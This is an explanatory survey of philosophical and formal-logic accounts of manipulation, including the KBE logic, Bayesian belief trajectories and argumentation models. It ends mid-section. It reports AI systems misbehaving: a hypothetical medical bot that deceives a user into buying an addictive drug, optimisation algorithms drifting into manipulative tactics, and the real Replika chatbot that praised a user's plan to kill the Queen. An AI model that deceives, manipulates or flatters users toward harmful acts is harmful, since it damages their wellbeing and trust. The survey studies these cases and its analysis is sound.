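# Manipulation as gradual influence on beliefs: how formal models state the conditions

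## What separates manipulation from persuasion, and what gradual change adds

Manipulation is a form of influence that most writers distinguish from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and from coercion, which works by making threats. Philosophers disagree about how manipulation works. The usual examples include flattery, guilt trips, misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's). Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) and revised it in March 2026, notes that until recently few philosophers studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, as something that might invalidate a patient's consent. Much of the interest now comes from worries about online platforms.

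Manipulation often takes time. One agent, the influencer, may shift the beliefs of another, the target, over weeks through remarks that nobody would object to individually. Logicians, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of this kind of influence. Such models need a condition that separates manipulation from persuasion, and two stories show why that condition is hard to state.

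A physics teacher has a pupil who is fairly sure that heavy things fall faster than light ones. She tells him at the start that he is wrong, air resistance aside, and that the next six lessons will explain why. Each week she gives one demonstration, such as dropping two balls of different weight from a window, or a coin and a feather in a tube with the air pumped out. He can ask for any test he likes, including ones that seem to favour his view, such as dropping a feather in the open air. By the sixth week he has changed his mind.

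A financial adviser has a client who doubts that a fund will do better than her savings account. He earns a commission if she buys, but doesn't tell her. Once a week for six weeks, he calls her with a piece of good news about the fund, such as a good quarter, a well-known investor buying in, or falling fees. Every item is true, but about as much bad news comes out in the same weeks and he passes on none of it. By the sixth call she has changed her mind, and she buys.

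A list of the dates, statements and degrees of confidence could be identical for the two stories. Most people would still call the adviser manipulative but not the teacher, so a good definition of manipulation should distinguish them.

### Credence, odds and outright belief

The formal models need a number for how strongly someone believes something. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, as a probability between 0 and 1. Say the client's credence that the fund will beat her savings account is 0.2. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence for a claim divided by the credence against it:

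odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The client starts at odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. On the first call she hears about the good quarter. Suppose a good quarter has a probability of 0.6 if the fund is the better choice and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so her odds double to 1 to 2, and her credence (the odds divided by one plus the odds) rises to one third.

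Five more items of the same strength double the odds five more times, as long as the items are independent given whether the claim is true. Her credences after the six calls are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. A sequence of belief states like this is a belief trajectory. Her credence rises in uneven steps, but each call adds the same amount to her log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a credence p, because doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to their logarithm. Her log-odds start at −1.39 and end at 2.77.

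People also believe things outright, without attaching a number. Some models represent this with a belief threshold, so that the target believes a claim once her credence in it passes a set level. If that level is 0.9, the client starts to believe in the fund after the sixth call, even though that call moves her credence the least, by about 0.05. It would therefore be a mistake to identify the moment of manipulation as the moment she became a believer.

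We can't distinguish the adviser from the teacher by this arithmetic, since the pupil's belief could pass through the same six numbers. They differ because the adviser left out unfavorable evidence. Suppose there were six bad reports, each as strong against the fund as a good report was for it. A client who heard all twelve would end where she began, at 0.2. The adviser's client handled each item correctly as a fact about the fund, but she mistakenly treated "he told me about a good quarter" as the same evidence as "there was a good quarter", when he would never have told her about a bad one.

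### What philosophers have taken manipulation to be

Noggle sorts accounts of manipulation into three rough groups: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. He places the view that manipulation is hidden influence in the first group, though it has enough defenders to deserve separate discussion.

The idea that manipulation bypasses deliberation fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes past and the viewer buys a Coke without deliberating. Taken literally, it fits little else. Guilt trips and exaggeration both work through the target's deliberation, and the adviser's client deliberates on every call. Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview, because a person's clothes on one morning are hardly a rational basis for conclusions about the rest of the year. Other writers describe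 manipulation as damaging reasoning instead of bypassing it. Moti Gorin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". This describes the adviser, who would have praised the fund whatever the news. Noggle worries that there are too many kinds of reasons (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and more) to judge the definition until somebody specifies which kind it means.

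Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) give the best-known statement of the hidden-influence view in *Online Manipulation*, where they define manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) explains that influence is covert when its targets are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it. Applying this concealment condition requires specifying exactly what the target doesn't know. The client knows that the adviser rings her and may well guess that he wants her to buy, but she doesn't know how he picks the news.

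The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a teenager nagging for a new phone. The parent can see the influence, the method and the aim, but people still call it manipulation. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) manipulation*, concludes from overt cases that the hidden-influence view is wrong, and proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer does not care whether the method shows the target any reasons. Hidden influence can also be unobjectionable. Nobody minds if the teacher puts the vacuum tube first because surprised pupils pay attention, without telling the pupil why, even though this hides part of how the influence works.

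Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as interference that is deceptive and goes against the putative will of the person being influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this as a trickery account, though the deception condition is close to concealment. The condition about the will adds something new. The pupil presumably wants to be right about falling bodies, so the teacher is not manipulating her even if she keeps her lesson plan to herself. But the same condition oddly excludes tricking a friend into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner, which looks like manipulation in a good cause.

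Trickery accounts treat deception as a special case of a broader kind of influence. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that norms or ideals govern beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. In Noggle's version, the ideals are the influencer's own, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the approach influencer-centered. Others, including Jason Hanna, want an objective standard.

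Noggle himself raises peer pressure as a counterexample, since adolescents who push a friend to smoke need not plant any false belief or unsuitable emotion. The adviser story raises a different difficulty if the fund is excellent and the adviser knows it. The same six calls then lead the client to a true belief. He does not trick her if the ideal for belief is truth alone, but he does if the ideal also requires that a belief rest on a fair sample of the evidence. The second reading seems better for gradual cases, because the verdict then depends on how the client reached her belief rather than on how the market turns out.

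Pressure accounts start from cases of manipulation that don't involve trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it. The three writers place manipulation like this between argument and coercion. The adviser never pressures his client, so he is a counterexample to the claim that all manipulation is pressure, but most writers who give pressure accounts claim only that some of it is.

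In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to bring the two halves together. He argues that pressure works when the target acts akratically (against her own better judgement), as when a parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. Since an akratic choice and a faulty belief are both mistakes, he concludes that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. He has since gone over the main elements of this "Mistake Account" in a paper that the Journal of Practical Ethics lists among its *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). The account handles the adviser case well, because the client makes an identifiable mistake about how the news reached her, whether or not the fund is any good. Its weakness is the claim about akrasia, since a parent who gives in for the sake of a quiet evening may be acting entirely reasonably by her own standards, and the child has still manipulated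 her.

Shlomo Cohen, the other author in that exchange, doubts that manipulation has a definition. In his 2025 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, manipulation is a cluster concept. Influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees, in features such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and no subset of these features is both necessary and sufficient. If he is right, a formal model that states exact conditions can at best cover part of the concept. Such a model is still useful, but a single counterexample counts for less against it than its critics might like.

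### False beliefs from true statements

Everything the adviser told his client was true, so it matters whether a person can mislead without deceiving. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that people often do, and gives examples in which nobody communicates anything untrue. A drug company colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and the public falsely comes to believe that they are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. A seller makes a house smell of pine, and buyers overestimate its worth. One shop announces a three percent surcharge for credit cards, a nearby shop describes the same terms as a discount for cash, and customers wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper.

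Cohen distinguishes two ways judgement can go wrong. Deception interferes with the content of judgement, so the victim reasons normally from false data. Misleading manipulation interferes with its form, so the victim reasons badly from data that may be accurate. Deception therefore requires the deceiver to communicate a falsehood that directly causes the false belief. Cohen counts a false implication as a falsehood, so a technically true sentence can deceive if competent listeners would take it to mean something untrue.

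Cohen also concludes that deception always counts against an action, while manipulation often needs no excuse. In his view, the duty not to communicate falsehoods is negative, whereas a duty to make sure that others reason soundly from what they hear would be positive, and positive duties are weaker or don't exist. He points out that people smile to ease a conversation, or wait for a good moment to ask a favour, without wronging anyone.

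The adviser is hard to classify under this scheme. Each of his statements is true, which points to manipulation, but the client's judgement works normally on a skewed supply of facts, which is how Cohen describes deception. Cohen could answer that leaving out bad news deflects her attention and so interferes with the form of her judgement. Or he could answer that a professional who offers "this week's news" implies that he isn't holding back the other half, in which case the adviser has communicated a falsehood. Cohen does say that a seller who concealed a defect in a house would be deceiving the buyer. Which answer is right seems to depend on what the client had a right to assume about the calls. Either way, the adviser would pass a test that covered only false statements. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, contends that non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than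 he suggests.

### Three senses of "gradual"

*Anatomy of deception* (Mechner, 2010) is a rare attempt to classify slow deception. Francis Mechner, a behavioural psychologist, treats deception broadly, as any case in which one party's act leads another to misperceive, mispredict or miss a consequence. In the gradual form, the deceiver repeats an act, and each repetition slightly changes the size or probability of some consequence. His examples include repeated exposure to a false rumour and a victim lulled into a false sense of security. The process can also run in reverse, as when an embezzler leaves a growing trail of evidence. Mechner adds that the misperception can appear or vanish suddenly even if the misleading cues build up smoothly. The client's sixth call is an example, in which a belief threshold causes the sudden change. Mechner's scheme doesn't distinguish the adviser from the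 teacher, since the only relevant contrast he draws is "gradual or sudden".

"Gradual" can mean several things, one of which is that each change is small. Each call moves the client's log-odds by 0.69, and a more patient adviser could move them by 0.07 per call over sixty calls. The size of the steps matters mainly for detection, because a target who would notice and question a large change may not notice a series of small ones. Small steps have no moral weight of their own, since good teaching also relies mostly on them.

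Gradual influence can also consist of many moves that are each innocent when taken alone. A move's size doesn't determine whether it is innocent, since a small step may contain a lie and an honest revelation may overturn someone's view in an afternoon. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), malevolent senders could tell the truth until a key period and then lie in it. They used this tactic far more often than standard game theory predicts, and it brought them a higher expected payoff. The true early messages made the later lie effective.

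Definitions that examine influence one act at a time have trouble with moves of this kind. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes a book in which the philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a right against actions that "significantly alter our mental states" by processes insensitive to reasons. One telephone call about a good quarter probably does not alter anything significantly, but six together do. The natural repair is to judge the whole series, or the policy behind it. That test distinguishes the teacher from the adviser, because the teacher would have shown the pupil a demonstration that went against her, while the adviser would have kept quiet about unfavourable evidence.

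In the remaining sense, the influencer changes the target's standards of judgement. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an influencer can leave the evidence unchanged and alter the likelihood ratio that the target assigns to it. Suppose the client's credence is 0.8 and she reads a newspaper warning about the fund. If she gives the warning a ratio of 1/4, her odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and her credence drops to 0.5. If the adviser has spent the previous two months remarking that journalists never understand funds, she may give it a ratio of 1 and stay at 0.8. Gaslighting is the extreme version, in which the target learns to discount herself as a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may leave her more open to further manipulation, so that the early steps make the later ones easier.

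The honest teacher is a serious problem for any simple rule, because she also changes her pupil's standards. At first he took a feather drifting down in the open air as strong evidence for his view. By the end he gives it almost no weight, because he has learned to consider how the air affected its fall. In both stories a likelihood ratio has moved towards 1. A model can distinguish the pupil who has learned something from the one who has lost something only if it specifies what the ratio should be, and Bayes' rule does not determine that.

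### The questions a definition has to answer

Manipulation may change a credence, an outright belief, a standard of judgement, or only what the target does. A definition based on outright belief will not cover the first five telephone calls, and one based on credence in the fund will not cover the remarks about journalists.

The adviser has a plan, but Marcia Baron argues that manipulation doesn't require a plan to mislead. On her view, it is enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which an algorithm tries out variations of a website and keeps those that raise a target figure. The algorithm may end up using tactics that people would call manipulative in a human being, even though nobody intended them.

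The part that must stay hidden could be the influence itself, the way it works or the influencer's motive. The adviser conceals only the last two. Telling the client about the commission would reveal the motive, but not that half the news is missing.

Neither falsity nor harm to the target explains what is objectionable about the change when the adviser's fund turns out well. Susser and his co-authors point to lost autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. It might instead matter whether the target would approve of the change on learning how it came about. The pupil would probably thank his teacher if he knew how she chose her demonstrations, whereas the client would probably want her money back if she knew how the adviser had influenced her.

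## A seller who builds trust: a logic of deliberate and hidden influence

A seller on a shopping website tells a customer that he can trust her about a product's quality, that he won't find a better one anywhere, and that he is free to check all this for himself. He buys the product. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) uses this exchange to illustrate a logic called KBE, in which one agent manipulates another if and only if she deliberately uses him to get something done or to prevent it, and makes sure to conceal this from him. The remark about checking is part of the technique, since social psychologists have found that telling people they are free to choose can strongly influence what they choose.

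The concealment condition comes from social science. Leturc and Bonnet rely on Goodin, who held that manipulation happens invisibly, and on Sapir Handelman, who concluded that a target cannot recognise manipulative influence while it is going on. Their longer version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), keeps the same definition and compares it with how other fields of computer science treat manipulation.

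### Four worlds

KBE describes a situation by a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. The seller example has four.

| World | What happens | Customer trusts seller (p) | Customer buys (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | The seller builds trust to get the customer to buy | yes | yes |
| v | The customer trusts her and buys, but she does not deliberately influence him to buy | yes | yes |
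| u | The customer buys without trusting her, and knows that she meant to make him buy | no | yes |
| a | The customer neither trusts her nor buys | no | no |

An agent knows a claim if it is true in every world he can't rule out. The customer can't tell w from v. If w is the actual world, he knows that he trusts the seller and that he is buying, because both are true in w and v. He doesn't know whether she set out to make him buy, because she did in w but not in v. The seller can tell all four worlds apart.

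Belief works in the same way, except that the actual world need not be among the worlds the agent considers possible, so beliefs can be false. An agent believes whatever he knows. For simplicity, the customer in this example believes exactly what he knows. Neither knowledge nor belief comes in degrees, since the agent either rules a world out or doesn't. Leturc and Bonnet also don't assume that an agent who doesn't know something knows that he doesn't know it, which would be a demanding assumption about people.

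### Effects and deliberate effects

Suppose a man crashes his car to claim on the insurance, and somebody on the road dies. Leturc and Bonnet say he crashed the car deliberately but did not deliberately kill anyone. An earlier logic of social influence, by Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor, cannot make this distinction because it treats a result as deliberate if the agent's choice ensures it and it was not going to happen anyway. The death meets both conditions, since the victim would have lived if the driver had chosen otherwise.

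KBE has two action operators. Eᵢφ means that agent i's actions lead to φ, even as a side effect. Dᵢφ (Eᵈᵢφ in the original notation) means that i brings φ about deliberately. To interpret D, the model lists the results that the agent deliberately brings about in each world, and represents each result as the set of worlds in which it occurs. For example, a driver's list can include "the car is wrecked" but not "somebody is dead", even though E holds for both. Troquard (2014) explains in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* that logics of this family describe what an agent brings about but not how.

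Under the rules for D, a deliberate effect is always an actual effect, so KBE describes only successful manipulation. Nobody can deliberately bring about something that is true in every world. Agents know what they are and aren't deliberately bringing about. An agent who deliberately brings about two results also deliberately brings about their combination, but the reverse does not hold. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, a person who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not thereby deliberately eat the dough and deliberately eat the hazelnuts.

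Because results are sets of worlds, D cannot distinguish two results that occur in exactly the same worlds. If no one dies without a crash, and the modeller leaves out any world where the driver crashes and nobody dies, then the driver counts as killing deliberately after all. This also causes a problem in the seller example.

### The definition at work

The core of the definition, for an influencer i, a target j and a result φ, is:

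Dᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼφ)

In the formula, Eⱼφ means that the target's actions lead to φ, and DᵢEⱼφ means that the influencer deliberately gets him to act that way. ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼφ means that the target does not know about this influence. The outer D means that the influencer deliberately brings about both the target's action and his ignorance.

The full formula allows for a larger plan. It holds if the influencer deliberately brings about these two things together with some further claim ψ, taken from a finite set of claims that the agents can reason about. Leturc and Bonnet need this clause because an influencer can deliberately bring about a combination of things without deliberately bringing about each one. They point out that the formula can therefore miss manipulation if the set leaves out the relevant claim.

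For the purchase q, the definition applies in world w, and five steps show why.

1. The customer's actions lead to a purchase in w, v and u, so Eⱼq corresponds to the set {w, v, u}.
2. This set is on the seller's list in w and in u, but not in v or a. She therefore deliberately gets him to buy in w and u only.
3. He knows this only if it is true in every world that he can't rule out. In w he can't rule out v, where it is false, so he doesn't know it. He knows it only in u. His ignorance corresponds to {w, v, a}.
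4. The set {w, v, a} is on her list in w, so she deliberately keeps him ignorant there.
5. By the rule for combinations, she also deliberately brings about the overlap of the two sets, {w, v}, and the formula is true.

Leturc and Bonnet derive the second step in a longer way that shows what the trust is for. The seller's list in w includes {w, v}, which represents the result that the customer trusts her. It also includes {w, u, a}, which represents her strategy: if she deliberately wins his trust, she deliberately gets him to buy. Together these imply that she deliberately gets him to buy.

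In both v and w, the seller deliberately wins the customer's trust. The customer therefore knows that she is trying to be trusted, and would learn nothing new if she admitted it. But he doesn't know whether she is using his trust to sell him something.

In world v, the seller wants to be trusted but does not deliberately influence the purchase, so she should not count as a manipulator with respect to it. The official formula nevertheless comes out true in v. The set {w, v} is on her list there because it is the set of worlds in which the buyer trusts her, and it is also the set of worlds in which he buys without knowing that she deliberately got him to. As in the car crash, two different results correspond to the same set of worlds.

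Leturc and Bonnet left some scenarios out to keep the example readable, including one where the customer trusts the seller but doesn't buy. Adding that scenario would separate the two results, but the formula would still be true in v. The seller's list there also contains {v} on its own, and the stock includes "the seller does not deliberately get the customer to buy", which can serve as the further claim ψ. With this ψ, the combined result is exactly {v}. The seller would then be manipulating the customer into a purchase as part of a plan that includes not deliberately getting him to buy.

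A stricter definition would require two separate deliberate effects, DᵢEⱼq and Dᵢ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼq. Both are true in w and false in v. This definition would exclude an influencer who plans the combination of effects but neither one separately, which is the case the ψ clause was meant to cover. That seems a less serious error than classifying the seller in v as a manipulator.

### Variants and neighbouring concepts

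Leturc and Bonnet distinguish eight forms of manipulation by varying three features of the formula. Manipulation is strong if the target performs the action deliberately (Dⱼφ), as when somebody steers voters towards a candidate, and soft if the target's actions merely lead to the result (Eⱼφ). It is constructive if the influencer gets the target to do something and destructive if the influencer prevents the target from doing it. An eclipse attack, in which a hacker cuts one computer off from the rest of a network without that computer detecting an attack, is destructive.

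Concealment is epistemic if the target doesn't know about the influence, and doxastic if he doesn't even believe there is any. If a customer rightly suspects the seller but can't be sure, the concealment is epistemic but not doxastic. In world w all four constructive forms apply, since the customer buys on purpose and his knowledge and beliefs coincide.

Similar formulas cover the neighbouring concepts. The table leaves out the ψ clause, which all of them share.

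| Concept | Core formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong manipulation | Dᵢ(Dⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢDⱼφ) | i deliberately gets j to do something on purpose and keeps him from knowing that she did |
| Coercion | Dᵢ(Dⱼφ ∧ KⱼDᵢDⱼφ) | i deliberately gets j to do something on purpose and makes sure he knows that she did |
| Persuasion | DᵢBⱼφ | i deliberately gets j to believe φ |
| Source concealment | Dᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢBⱼφ) | i deliberately gets j to believe φ and keeps him from knowing that she did |

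Source concealment is a kind of deception. Leturc and Bonnet give the example of a trader who spreads a rumour to get others to buy or sell without knowing that it is part of his strategy. They treat a credible lie as a separate case, in which the influencer gets the target to believe the opposite of what she believes and hides her own belief from him.

The formula for coercion differs from the one for strong manipulation by a single negation sign. Leturc and Bonnet illustrate coercion with a robber who points a gun and makes sure the victim sees it, but nothing in the formula represents the gun. In world u the customer buys without trusting the seller and knows that she meant him to buy. Leturc and Bonnet conclude that she coerces him, although she has not threatened him. By the same reasoning, the physics teacher coerces her pupil if she openly asks him to drop two balls from a window and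 he does. The formula represents the openness of coercion but not the pressure, which their verbal description includes.

The definition of persuasion requires just as little. The influencer doesn't have to offer reasons, so a successful hypnotist persuades. When the teacher changes what the pupil believes about falling bodies, she persuades him, but KBE correctly doesn't count this as manipulation because she tells him at the outset what she is doing. That result depends only on her openness, not on the quality of her evidence.

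KBE also implies that if one agent deliberately gets another to bring about a result, the first agent brings it about too (DᵢEⱼφ implies Eᵢφ). Leturc and Bonnet take this to mean that a manipulator shares responsibility for what the target does. The principle applies equally to polite requests and tricks, so it can't help distinguish them.

### From belief to choice: a bot that sells a drug

In KBE the seller gets the customer to buy, but the logic doesn't explain how the customer's trust leads to the purchase. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) explain this step in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, using a different logic developed with Lorini and Sartor. In their example, John has back pain and visits a medical website, where a bot recommends a drug that it describes as a complete cure with no risk of dependency. In the model the bot knows that the drug is addictive, though Bonnet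 and colleagues note that "knows" is shorthand when applied to software. John buys the drug and starts taking it. He stops when his wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet.

In this logic, an influencer persuades a target if she knowingly and deliberately sees to it that he will believe something at the next moment. She influences him if she knowingly and deliberately sees to it that, at the next moment, he will rationally bring something about. The logic uses a simple theory of rational choice, in which every possible future is good, bad or neutral for an agent. An optimist compares actions by the best outcome he finds plausible for each and picks one that no alternative beats, while a pessimist compares them by the worst.

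John is an optimist. After the bot's message, he believes that taking the drug will end the pain without making him an addict, and that none of his other options will turn out well. So he takes it. Because the bot knows in advance that he will believe the message and how he will choose, it influences him through persuasion. Ann also influences him, but she does it by removing an option and leaves his beliefs unchanged. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation.

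In this logic, roughly as in Lorini and Sartor's earlier work, an agent brings about a result "deliberately" when its choice ensures the result and the result was not inevitable. The 2021 definitions add that the agent must know this. This excuses a driver who had no idea that anyone was on the road, but not one who foresaw the death and didn't want it, whereas KBE can excuse both.

The bot also deceives John. Bonnet and colleagues define deception as persuading someone of a claim that one believes to be false. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver believes the target will be worse off for believing the claim, benevolent if she believes he will be better off, and reckless if she doesn't know. They call it "smooth talking" when the influencer is unsure whether the claim is true. Concealment is not part of any of these definitions. Misleading someone with true statements counts as ordinary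 persuasion.

The logic therefore classifies the financial adviser who passes on only good news by what he thinks of the fund, regardless of his silence about the bad news. He persuades his client if he believes the fund will beat the savings account, deceives her if he believes it won't, and smooth-talks her if he has no idea. The teacher correctly counts as an honest persuader, but so does an adviser who sincerely believes in his fund and hides half the evidence about it.

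### Beliefs, methods and time

KBE restricts manipulation to getting people to act or preventing them from acting. Through the first five calls, the adviser's client does nothing about the fund. If the adviser wanted her only to think well of it, the influence would at most count as source concealment, which KBE classifies as deception. Leturc and Bonnet chose this restriction openly, and a reader who dislikes it can call source concealment "manipulation of belief" without losing anything. A second difficulty, which concerns what the influencer hides, is harder to resolve by renaming.

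If the client guesses that her adviser is deliberately getting her to buy, the concealment condition fails and KBE does not classify him as a manipulator, even though she does not know how he selects the news. Leturc and Bonnet would probably want to count him as one. They write that advertising is normally open influence but becomes manipulation when the advertiser hides a selling technique, such as subliminal images. However, their formula cannot represent a hidden technique, because D leaves out the means. It can represent only whether the target knows that somebody deliberately brought about the result.

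Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises this issue for any hidden-influence account and adds that the hidden part could also be how the influencer produced the message. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) uses a broad definition, under which only some aspect of the influence has to stay outside the target's awareness, and the influencer may have either planned this or merely disregarded it. That definition covers the adviser even if he never thought about what his client could see.

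KBE could come close to this for an influencer who deliberately hides things. Let r be the claim that the adviser passes on only good news. The condition could then be that he deliberately both makes r true and keeps the client from knowing it, Dᵢ(r ∧ ¬Kⱼr). He would meet this condition whether or not she sees that he wants her to buy. But the modeller would have to decide which hidden facts matter. Otherwise the teacher would meet it too, because she didn't explain why she started with the vacuum tube.

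KBE doesn't represent time either. Its four worlds would be the same whether the seller built trust in one sentence or over six months. The 2021 logic represents time with an operator for "at the next moment", but it still treats belief as all or nothing, and the paper leaves graded beliefs to future work. The logic therefore can't express what the adviser's first five calls change, because they leave his client below the belief threshold.

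Applying "at the next moment" six times doesn't solve this. The adviser's first call does not ensure that his client will believe in the fund six weeks later, because he still has to choose to make the other five. The definition of persuasion applies to one choice at a time, so it doesn't cover a policy of making six calls. A framework that follows beliefs through a whole dialogue, such as the one in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025), suits gradual influence better.

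### Manipulation in the open

A mother tells her adult son every week that she will spend Sunday alone again, after all she has done for him. He knows what she is doing and why, and he visits. Most people would call this manipulation, but in KBE it isn't, because he knows that she is deliberately getting him to come. If she makes sure that he knows, it counts as coercion in KBE, which sounds too strong for something he could have refused.

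The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as open manipulation. Klenk adds the estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for buyers who know the trick, and the company that makes a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up even though they see the obstacle. All eight forms in KBE require concealment, so they do not cover these cases.

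Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that the intention is hidden even when the influence is not. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This may work for some guilt trips, since the mother could say that she was only telling her son how she felt. It doesn't work well for the teenager nagging for a phone, who has nothing to deny, and according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful that such tactics depend on deniability at all. The reply doesn't help KBE in any case, because KBE's formula already concerns what the influencer deliberately brings about, and the son knows what that is.

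A definition of manipulation could also accept pressure as an alternative to concealment. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) does something like this. Its definition of manipulation by a language system includes cases where the system makes a person worse off for not doing what it says, and it does not require an intention to manipulate. Klenk objects that either-or definitions like this don't explain what the alternatives have in common. They also complicate the remedy, since a disclaimer that would expose hidden influence does not relieve open pressure.

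KBE cannot express such a penalty for refusing, but the 2021 logic can, because it marks futures as good, neutral or bad for each agent. One could define pressure as the influencer ensuring that refusal leads to a bad future for the target. This would also add the threat missing from KBE's definition of coercion. But with only three values, a future in which the robber shoots and one in which a mother sulks could both be marked "bad", so the amount of pressure would not distinguish coercion from a guilt trip.

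One could also accept that KBE defines only covert manipulation. Klenk objects on moral grounds to treating covert manipulation as the whole concept. If manipulation stops as soon as the target sees through it, the obvious remedy is to train targets to be more alert, when it would be fairer to regulate the people who manipulate them. Suppose somebody tells the customer in world w what the seller is up to, and he buys anyway because he has come to like her. Her plan has worked just as she intended, but under KBE she no longer counts as having manipulated him.

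## A chatbot that encouraged an attack: manipulation in a dialogue of arguments

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle found a man in a metal mask holding a loaded crossbow. The man, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail, told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. Chail later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and five more on licence. He was to start the sentence in a high-security psychiatric hospital, the BBC (2023) reported.

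Chail had spent much of that December talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created with the chatbot app Replika. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. In one, Chail wrote that he thought his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was very wise. When he asked why, it answered that it knew he was very well trained.

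Brännström and colleagues use these four messages as the worked example for a formal model of manipulation. They understand manipulation as intentionally influencing an agent's beliefs in a predictable direction, with or without explicit falsehoods. The model sets three conditions for manipulation: belief change, concealment and intent. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves call these conditions necessary and sufficient in *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, the conference poster for the same work. Unlike KBE, the logic used for the example of the trust-building seller, the model records what both agents believe after every message.

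### Arguments that support and attack each other

The model builds on a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which is a diagram of a debate. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how credible it is on its own. Arrows show which arguments attack others (→) and which support them (⇒). A strength function computes each argument's strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

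The chatbot example has four arguments, each with a base score of 0.3:

- pu (user): it is my purpose to assassinate the Queen
- w (chatbot): that's very wise
- why (user): why's that?
- tr (chatbot): you are very well trained

Here w supports pu, why attacks w, and tr attacks why. A question counts as an attack because it weakens a claim until someone answers it well.

Many strength functions exist, and Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues set out four standard ones in *Belief Function Propagation in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. Suppose one argument with a base score of 0.3 supports another with the same base score, and no other argument affects either. Under DF-QuAD, the supported argument's strength rises 30 percent of the way from 0.3 to 1, ending at 0.51. Under the quadratic energy model, it rises only about 8 percent of the way, ending at 0.36. If the belief threshold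 is 0.4, a person who hears both arguments would believe the supported one under DF-QuAD but not under the quadratic energy model.

### What each agent believes

Both agents see the same arguments but may believe different ones, so Brännström and colleagues give each agent a private set of beliefs about the arguments and the arrows. An agent can believe an argument, disbelieve it, or do neither.

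These beliefs affect how strong an argument is for that agent. The poster's procedure removes every arrow the agent disbelieves, then adds each belief as an extra argument that supports its object and each disbelief as an extra argument that attacks it. In the poster's example, q supports p and p supports h. The base scores of q, p and h are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, each belief counts for 0.2, supports add and attacks subtract. For an agent who believes the whole chain, h has a strength of 2.0. The other agent asserted q without believing it and doesn't think it supports p, so for her h has a strength of 1.4.

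Three rules determine what an agent believes at the next step:

- Attack axiom: if the agent believes p, believes that p attacks q, and believes in no support for q, he will disbelieve q.
- Support axiom: if the agent believes p, believes that p supports q, and believes in no attack on q, he will believe q.
- Inertia: a belief that neither axiom changes stays as it was.

In symbols, the attack axiom is Bᵗp ∧ Bᵗ(p → q) ∧ not Bᵗ(r ⇒ q) ⊃ ¬Bᵗ⁺¹q, where t is the step. The support axiom swaps the two arrows and drops the ¬.

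If an agent believes in both an attack on q and a support for it, neither axiom applies and he keeps his old opinion. The axioms don't take the strength of arguments into account, so a single weak objection can cancel out ten good supporting arguments.

### Honesty, intent and concealment

An agent who asserts something is truthful if she believes it, lies if she disbelieves it, and bluffs if she neither believes nor disbelieves it. These labels describe how an influencer manipulates someone, but the definition of manipulation doesn't require any of them.

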